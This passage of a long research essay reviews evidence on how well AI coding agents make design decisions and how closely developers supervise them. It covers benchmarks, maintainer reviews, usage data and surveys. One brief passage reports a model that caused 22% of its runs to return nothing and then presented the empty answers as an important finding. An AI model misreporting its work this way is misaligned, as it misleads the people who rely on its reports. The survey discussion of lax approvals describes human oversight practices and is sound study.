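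Six months later the firm lets customers pay in instalments, and the service closes an invoice when the payments equal its total. A customer pays a $211.20 invoice in two parts, $70.40 and $140.80. In standard floating-point arithmetic these add up to 211.20000000000002, so the invoice stays open and the customer gets a reminder. The agent fixes this by rounding both figures before it compares them. Next the firm adds card payments through Stripe, which expects whole cents. If code multiplies 19.99 by 100 and drops the fraction, it charges 1998 cents, because the product comes out slightly below 1999. The agent adds another rounding step.

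Each fix is small and makes the tests pass again, so the test results never show that the storage format is the cause. But every later feature that compares or converts money needs its own rounding, and forgetting it anywhere creates a new bug. The format also gets harder to replace as more code and more stored invoices depend on it. A developer who knew what to look for could have caught the fault on the first day by reading one line of the database definition.

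### Programs that agents have to extend

A benchmark can detect faults like this only if agents have to build on their own earlier choices. Multi-step SWE does this with chained tasks, but it scores only the program's behaviour. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) also measures the code itself. It has 36 problems with three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets new requirements and extends its own code without seeing the tests or the earlier conversation. The requirements specify only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the whole internal structure.

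In one problem, the agent builds, over five checkpoints, a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files. The later ones add, in order, JavaScript and C++, searches that match the structure of code instead of its text, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program has to rework it when the second and fifth checkpoints add languages, which it could avoid by giving each language its own component.

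The first of the two measures, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and so rises with every "if" and every loop. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose one function in the invoicing service has a complexity of 25 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 250. The other ten each have a complexity of 5 and 25 lines, which gives them a combined mass of 250. Erosion is then 50%. Splitting the large function into five pieces of complexity 5 would reduce erosion to zero, even if it made the code harder to follow.

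The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, telling them only to solve the specification. The columns for passed tests show the share of the 196 checkpoints at which the program passed all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints; all tests of the new requirements; and just the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows:

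| Model | All tests | New requirements | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 51% | 33% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 76% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | 73% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 75% | 44% |
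| GLM 5.1 | 9.7% | 13.8% | 40.3% | 71% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 76% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1% | 16.8% | 57.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Composer 2 | 6.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 72% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.1% | 13.8% | 53.1% | 66% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6% | 9.7% | 39.8% | 72% | 44% |
| GPT-5.3 Spark | 3.1% | 8.2% | 29.1% | 68% | 48% |
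| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 73% | 47% |

No model solved a whole problem. The rates are low partly because the team deliberately dropped problems that the strongest agents could solve in one go, and partly because a single early mistake can make an agent fail every later checkpoint.

The code usually got worse as the agents extended it. Erosion rose in 77% of attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model first used a standard library to read command-line options, but by the end it had replaced the library with a loop that handled seven options, each in two nearly identical branches. It never moved the repeated code into its own function. Checkpoints also became 2.2 times as expensive between the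 start and the end of a problem.

### How the code compares with people's

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. The projects averaged 34% erosion and 19% verbosity, about half the agents' averages of 68% and 44%. Projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars scored about the same as famous ones, so the projects' popularity doesn't explain the gap. Agents' erosion also grew faster, by 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.5 points between sampled versions of the human projects. This comparison of growth rates is weak, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a change to an established project may only fix a typo.

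It's also unclear how much harm the erosion did. It was almost uncorrelated with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only weakly correlated with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). Program length correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). So the benchmark shows that agents write tangled code, but gives little evidence that the tangling made them fail.

Neither measure would detect the floating-point amounts, because short, tidy functions can still store money in the wrong format. The effects of such a choice would show only in the test results and the costs, mixed with the effects of everything else that makes later checkpoints hard.

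### Telling agents to write better code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two longer prompts on three models. One listed habits of verbose and overcomplicated code to avoid. The other required a written plan before any code. Each cell shows the result with the basic prompt and then with the longer one:

| Model | Erosion, list of bad habits | All tests passed, list of bad habits | Erosion, plan first | All tests passed, plan first |
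|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% → 42% | 11.2% → 11.2% | 64% → 55% | 11.2% → 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% → 28% | 10.7% → 9.2% | 51% → 39% | 10.7% → 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% → 21% | 14.8% → 9.2% | 49% → 29% | 14.8% → 8.2% |

The list of bad habits brought both newer models' erosion below the human average. Yet in most cases the code still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as before. Only GPT-5.4 with the list had better code at the end of a problem than at the start. The longer prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12% on average.

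The drop in passed tests is harder to interpret. For GPT-5.5 it is 11 to 13 checkpoints out of 196. Part of the drop may be luck, because the basic-prompt figures come from each model's best run with that prompt. Still, cleaner code didn't help the agents pass more checkpoints, and it should have if poor structure was holding them back. Problems of three to eight steps may be too short for good structure to help.

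Planning first is also different from what Garg and Deschryver recommend, because the agent wrote the plan and nobody corrected it.

### Would maintainers merge it?

Experienced reviewers can recognise faults that no formula captures. In March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for problems from SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models wrote the fixes, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told who had written each fix, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests.

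Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human fixes that these projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted 68% of those. METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. The corrected acceptance rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

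Some rejected fixes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4's fixes were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected fixes failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did clearly worse on quality than the Claude models.

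The human versions of these fixes change only about 17 lines on average, within an architecture someone else chose long ago, so the review is better evidence of whether agents respect a design than of whether they can make one. In an earlier review, METR looked at larger changes, averaging more than 500 lines in the human versions, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR examined four changes that passed the tests, and none was fit to merge.

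The agents METR tested had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise, so METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of mergeable work. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, includes maintainers' standards in its scoring. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each preparing its tasks, and wrote scoring guides that cover regressions as well as correct behaviour.

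### Projects that adopted Cursor

Neither benchmark shows what happens when people and agents work on a project together for months. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They identified these projects by a settings file that developers add to instruct Cursor's AI, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects without such a file.

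The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed. Suppose complexity rose by 60% in the adopting projects and by 13% in the others over the same months. The estimated effect of adoption would be 1.60 divided by 1.13, or an increase of about 42%. This estimate is valid only if complexity would have changed at the same rate in both groups without Cursor. The groups followed similar trends before adoption, but a team about to rush out a big new version might have been more likely to try the tool.

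| Outcome | Estimated change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
| Complexity of the code | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. A further analysis, which uses each project's earlier months to separate cause from effect, suggests that the extra warnings and complexity slowed down later work. The invoicing firm's rounding steps would slow its later work in the same way, but SlopCodeBench's erosion scores barely showed this effect. It may have shown up in the study by He and colleagues because they followed whole projects for months, with people doing part of the work.

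Duplication did not rise here, whereas in SlopCodeBench duplicated code nearly doubled during a problem. Perhaps developers removed copies that unsupervised agents would have left in. The checker also counts only fairly long duplicates, usually at least ten statements or 100 code elements.

The study can't show whether splitting the work would have prevented the damage, because a settings file doesn't record how much work developers delegated. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. Cursor's agent became its default mode only in February 2025, so many of these developers were using much weaker and less autonomous tools than those of late 2026.

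### Reused ideas and first attempts

The newest evidence about agents' judgement comes mostly from outside software. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against a list of requirements based on the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A model's score is the share of requirements it meets, and only 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task.

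*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. An employee who submitted any work at that level would have been asked to revise it. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then presented the empty answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. The experiment ran without crashing, so an automatic check might have passed it.

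A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

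These findings only partly apply to software design. Reusing ideas is a weakness in research but usually a strength in a business application. The best way to store the firm's invoices is to copy what payment companies have done for years. Agents also struggle to invent new methods, but that matters little here because the invoicing service doesn't need any. When Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to match the gains from a recent technique for training AI models, the best attempt achieved 15% of them.

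Settling for a first attempt is more worrying, because architecture involves comparing options before building on one. An agent that starts by storing money as floating-point numbers and never considers whole cents has made this mistake. Agents' preference for their own work also casts doubt on a common remedy, which is to ask an agent to review the design it has just produced. Deschryver avoids both problems by asking for several approaches and choosing between them himself, but this puts a person back in charge of the design.

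### Does the design still matter?

People write poor code too, as advocates of delegating the design can fairly point out. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human fixes that real projects had accepted, and erosion increased over time in 53% of the human projects that Orlanski and colleagues measured. But agents did worse on average in the same data, and, as Zechner warned, they write far more code.

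Developers can tell agents to refactor, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did when it had agents regularly search for violations of its rules. The closest test of this is in SlopCodeBench, where prompts asking for clean code during each change raised the level of quality but didn't stop the decline. A separate clean-up between changes, with no new feature to deliver, might work better, but none of these studies tried it. It would probably help most with duplication and oversized functions. It wouldn't make it safe to change how a service stores money, because that also means converting real customers' records.

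The evidence that newer models design better is mixed. Erosion fell from 73% with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% to 76% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. METR found weak signs that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but these faded when it counted only the best models of their time. All of these models are several generations old. A more recent impression comes from Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the changes people send him involve AI, and says that AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right within a year.

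Lamb (2026), who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a data-processing engine, is less impressed. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, he says he still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but treats a symptom or solves a problem nobody has. Both accounts may be accurate, because the projects attract different contributors. Neither maintainer counted good and bad changes.

Yegge and the dark-factory teams would object to all of these measures, because they argue that if agents maintain the code, it doesn't matter whether a person finds it pleasant to read. In SlopCodeBench, agents worked in eroded code almost as successfully as in clean code, which gives this argument some support. Some large projects have also begun to accept routine changes without human review. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the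 machine-learning library PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers. This is modeled on a system at Meta that merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and an AI review, while people still review the risky ones.

Lamb doesn't know of any valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. StrongDM's software and the game Spawn are possible counterexamples, but most accounts of them come from their own developers, and both are too new to show what maintenance will cost in five years. Longer code is also harder for agents to work with, as the SlopCodeBench correlations suggest, because they have to read the code before they can change it.

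Design also affects whether the program behaves correctly, not just how readable the code is. An agent may have no trouble working with a 240-line function, but the customer who paid $211.20 in two instalments will still be sent a reminder by mistake.

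## How well people supervise the work they hand over

The floating-point amounts would be easy to change if somebody noticed them early. Both ways of delegating need a person to check the work at some point, even if they only approve the agent's actions or judge the finished program. Usage records and surveys from 2026 suggest that people often check less than either approach requires.

### How long people let agents run

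The largest study of actual use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic had Claude classify data from millions of interactions, some in Claude Code and some through its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Anthropic also measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

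The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

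That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of close attention. In about 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users did not interrupt about 91% of turns, and usage records can't show whether they were watching. These users are also unusual. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent's work had probably stopped using it by then.

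People were also less involved in harder work. Through the API, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason it gives is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had. Another is that the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes, while METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

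Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figure measures how long a task takes a person, while its own measures how long the agent runs. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a task at Opus 4.5's horizon in about 41 minutes, so the gap at the 99.9th percentile could disappear.

The median turn is much shorter than that, but a short turn doesn't mean the user was holding the agent back. Many requests are small, and a developer may use twenty turns on one task. A 50% horizon is a poor target for delegation, and OpenAI's agents seldom finished tasks that long without help in March 2026. Users who kept their requests short may have judged the agents correctly.

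Anthropic's better evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The release of a better model, Opus 4.5, in November could explain both changes, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. Testing whether agents can handle more autonomy than users give them would require giving agents longer pieces of the same users' work and comparing the results. Until someone does that, the claim that they can is a reasonable guess, made by a company that earns more when people use its agents more. A higher rate of automatic approval today would partly reflect Claude Code's newer default, auto mode.

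### Careful reviewers, careless approvals

The survey by Wu and colleagues covers information missing from usage records, including how carefully people think they check agents' work. In August and September 2026, 203 developers rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The share who chose 4 or 5 was 53% for testing, 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. But 12% supervised agents closely even in testing, and 13% let them plan independently.

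Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. This seems to count against the idea that developers decide task by task, but about 70% of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it may come from developers adjusting autonomy differently, since one might trust agents with tests and another with documentation. The activity categories are also broad and may hide differences between tasks. For example, "testing" covers both the rate function's table of known rates and a rehearsal of the invoice conversion.

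About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, such as running a privileged command or changing a production setting. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which isn't a statistically significant difference. In the invoicing job, a developer might plan to read the conversion script carefully but absent-mindedly let the agent run it on the live database before reading it.

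Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, since people who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards to make up for it. Willison blames "confirmation fatigue" and says that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

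Reading all the code may not be feasible. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write, and 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain, which fits the rise in complexity He and colleagues measured in projects that adopted Cursor.

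All of these answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited mostly through LinkedIn and the paid survey site Prolific, and 64% of respondents who gave a country lived in the United States. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions, dropping 251 of the others because people finished suspiciously fast. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be sensible, so the 61% isn't a rate of mistakes.

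### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Most respondents (83%) said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The activities most often rated this way were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, reports a similar split. Among technical staff who used agents, 51% said agents had lowered their mental load and 31% said agents had raised it. Some wrote that prompting and reviewing could take more time than the agent saved.

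People can badly misjudge their own speed. METR's early-2025 trial of sixteen open-source maintainers, which Huang and colleagues recount, randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each of 246 real tasks. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the maintainers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

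That result describes old tools. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Both groups were somewhat faster with AI, but neither result clearly differed from zero:

| Evidence | Period | Estimated effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 16 developers | February to June 2025 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
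| METR, 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |
| Microsoft engineers (described below) | January to April 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests | 14.5% to 33.7% more |

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which suggests that the missing tasks affected the result.

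Timing also became unreliable, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran. A task might take two hours but need only 20 minutes of a person's attention. METR therefore considers this trial design unreliable, although its *Progress Report* (2026) says the newer tools do speed developers up. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

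The best newer evidence comes from Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which run in a terminal. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) tracked engineers who were using the tools in early January and compared their merged pull requests with a forecast based on engineers who never used them. Over the next four months, the users merged about 24% more pull requests than forecast. This gain showed no clear decline, unlike the short-lived gains that He and colleagues found with Cursor.

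But counting merged pull requests measures the amount of output, not its value or quality. The count also favours incremental delegation, because merging the invoicing feature in six pieces counts six times as much as merging it whole. Early users may have differed from other engineers in ways the forecast did not account for. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

The count also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing. A developer who reviews for eight hours a week would need almost ten if everyone merged 24% more changes of the same size. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026 from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Individual developers' output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. None of this evidence measures supervision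 time separately, so it can't show whether one large request or six small ones takes less time to supervise.

### Six small reviews or one large one

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied reviewers at one large software company. They interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Respondents said how often they met various problems, and whether this had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI:

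| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Reviewers had trouble with both the size and the number of changes. They had to work out a lot of context before they could judge a large change. When there were many changes, some reviewers switched between subjects more often, and 56% found it harder than before to keep up, while 22% found it easier. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Reviewing had become more mentally draining for 56%, while 24% disagreed.

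Most survey respondents who used AI for review thought it made their reviews better and faster, but they had slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than people who didn't use it, possibly because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. The survey relies on people's memories of how things used to be, and only 9% of those contacted gave usable answers. It mainly concerns colleagues' code, which is harder to review than code from one's own agent because the reviewer may not know what the author asked for.

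Older research mostly favours small changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a finding that the share of useful review comments falls as a change touches more files. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that mixing unrelated tasks in one change makes faults easier to miss. But changes can be too small. In *Does Order Matter?* (2026), pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of bugs that reviewers missed. The rate was higher for pull requests of two or three files and for those of 20 or more.

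One possible reason is that a tiny change gives the reviewer too little context. The invoicing firm's money type, for example, may look fine until the reviewer reads the other code that rounds the amounts a second time. The pattern doesn't prove this, because developers may use very small changes for urgent or awkward fixes. Still, it suggests that a developer who delegates in six steps should review some of the pieces together with the code that uses them.

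Even careful reviewers miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study of Mozilla, done before coding agents existed, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved code. The earlier calculation of working times therefore looks optimistic. One version assumed that the developer missed only 2% of failures in the small pieces, and that each missed failure added 20 hours. If the developer instead gets tired, and the share missed rises steadily from 2% in the first review to 20% in the sixth, the six pieces take 294 minutes on average instead of 166. A single request is then faster if its success rate is above about 50%, rather than 80%.

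Nobody has measured how quickly attention fades over six reviews in one day. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a slower version of the same effect. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects during the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews:

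- The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.
- The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

The average number of comments reviewers left on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably getting used to agents' code and inspecting it less. They cite the drop in comments as evidence, reasoning that reviewers whose trust was justified would have kept inspecting just as closely. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the code may have improved because the agents were updated during 2025 and developers may have learned which tasks to give them. Without a measure of code quality, it's impossible to tell from the study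 whether reviewers were careless or right to trust the agents. Counting the bugs found later in the approved changes would help.

Many developers look for ways to avoid reading everything an agent produces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky when an agent also wrote the tests. Others supervised more before the work began, by restricting what the agent could do or planning with it. This may be a better use of limited attention, because correcting one wrong assumption, about exchange rates for example, can prevent mistakes in several later changes.

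### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Supervision also has to leave somebody able to repair the program. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. The study randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so that students had to write most of the code themselves. Both used GPT-4.1. The students were not told that they would have to answer questions about their code afterwards.

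Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large gap. All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the chatbot did better.

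The agent showed its users every edit for approval, but this chance to review the code didn't give them as much understanding as writing it would have. Agent users who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand even less. This gives some support to working in small steps and reading each change. But Balepur and colleagues didn't assign students to different ways of prompting, so students who cared less may have both pasted more and learned less.

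The gap was smaller in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat model. The experimenter then planted errors in both, such as changing a plus sign to a minus. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

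Both experiments used small programs and weak models, and tested people in the same session. A developer returning to the invoicing service after six months will have forgotten much of the code anyway, including any written by hand. Neither experiment compared reviewing six agent-written pieces with accepting one large change, so it is still unknown how much understanding developers keep by delegating incrementally.

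Better agents won't necessarily make supervision easier. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. A developer whose agent gets half of its changes wrong will keep checking them, but one whose agent gets 99 out of 100 right may have stopped checking by the time the agent stores an amount of money in the wrong format.

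## When the agent stops to ask, and when it oversteps

A developer who no longer checks everything depends on the agent to ask about important decisions. Each question interrupts someone, but a wrong guess takes longer to fix as the agent builds more code on it.

### Three decisions in the invoicing job

Let *q* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *C* the time it takes to correct a wrong guess, and *a* the time a question costs the developer, including getting back to other work. On average, asking saves time if:

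q × C > a

Suppose a question costs ten minutes. With invented figures, three decisions in the one-line invoicing request compare as follows:

| Decision | Chance of a wrong guess | Time to correct it | Average cost of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which day's exchange rate the revenue report uses | 40% | 240 minutes | 96 minutes |
| How many decimal places yen amounts have | 1% | 60 minutes | Under 1 minute |
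| What to do on a day with no published rate | 30% | 30 minutes | 9 minutes |

The agent should ask about the revenue report, because only the finance team knows whether to use the rate from the day of issue or the day of payment. Asking about the yen wastes time because the agent can look up the answer.

Developers could reasonably disagree about how the agent should handle days with no published rate, such as Sundays. One might want it to use Friday's rate and mention this in its final report, since the rule is easy to change. Another might want it to ask first, because the firm can't recall an invoice with the wrong VAT figure once a customer has it.

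How long a question delays the work also depends on whether anyone is available to answer it. If the agent asks at midnight and waits for an answer, the developer loses a night's work instead of ten minutes. The agent can avoid most of that loss by noting the question and moving on to something that doesn't depend on the answer.

### Building a project from a vague request

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents build a project when the request leaves out most of the details. The 480 tasks come from open-source projects in 12 programming languages. The researchers wrote a full specification of each project, averaging about 6,800 tokens, and cut it down to a vague request of about 280. The agent could then ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user was a language model that could answer only from a record of the omitted details.

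Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases, 38.2%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 37.2%. But no model passed every case on more than 13 of the 480 tasks.

These two models recovered most of the hidden details, 69.6% for Opus 4.8 and 73.7% for GPT-5.5, though about a fifth of their questions matched nothing in the record. On 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues also varied how many questions GLM-5.1 could ask:

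| Questions allowed | Hidden details recovered | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 24 | 71.4% | 34.4% |

Agents allowed 24 questions instead of 16 recovered more details but didn't write better programs. Their results were three points lower, which could be chance with only 50 projects. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly reports that success often levelled off or fell as agents asked more, while the burden on users grew.

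Agents also had trouble using the answers. In another test, the team attached all the recorded answers to the vague request before the agents started. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original specification, probably because they had to assemble the requirements from fragments.

Tests the agent could run helped much more. When the workspace contained ready-made example tests, GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it could have got the same examples by asking. It also did better on cases the examples didn't include. In the invoicing job, the developer would probably gain more by supplying the accountant's ten invoices as runnable tests than by waiting for the agent to ask how VAT works.

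### How much the answers are worth

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured the value of asking more directly. They adapted 100 software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent first inspected the files and questioned a simulated client for as long as it liked. It then had to write the software with no further contact, and a task counted as solved only if the software passed every acceptance test. Two models also did the same tasks without asking anything, and with the complete requirements from the start:

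| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the performance gap between working with no answers and working with complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, solved 67% of the tasks when it asked questions first. GLM-5.3 Flash, which came last, did about as well when it had the complete requirements.

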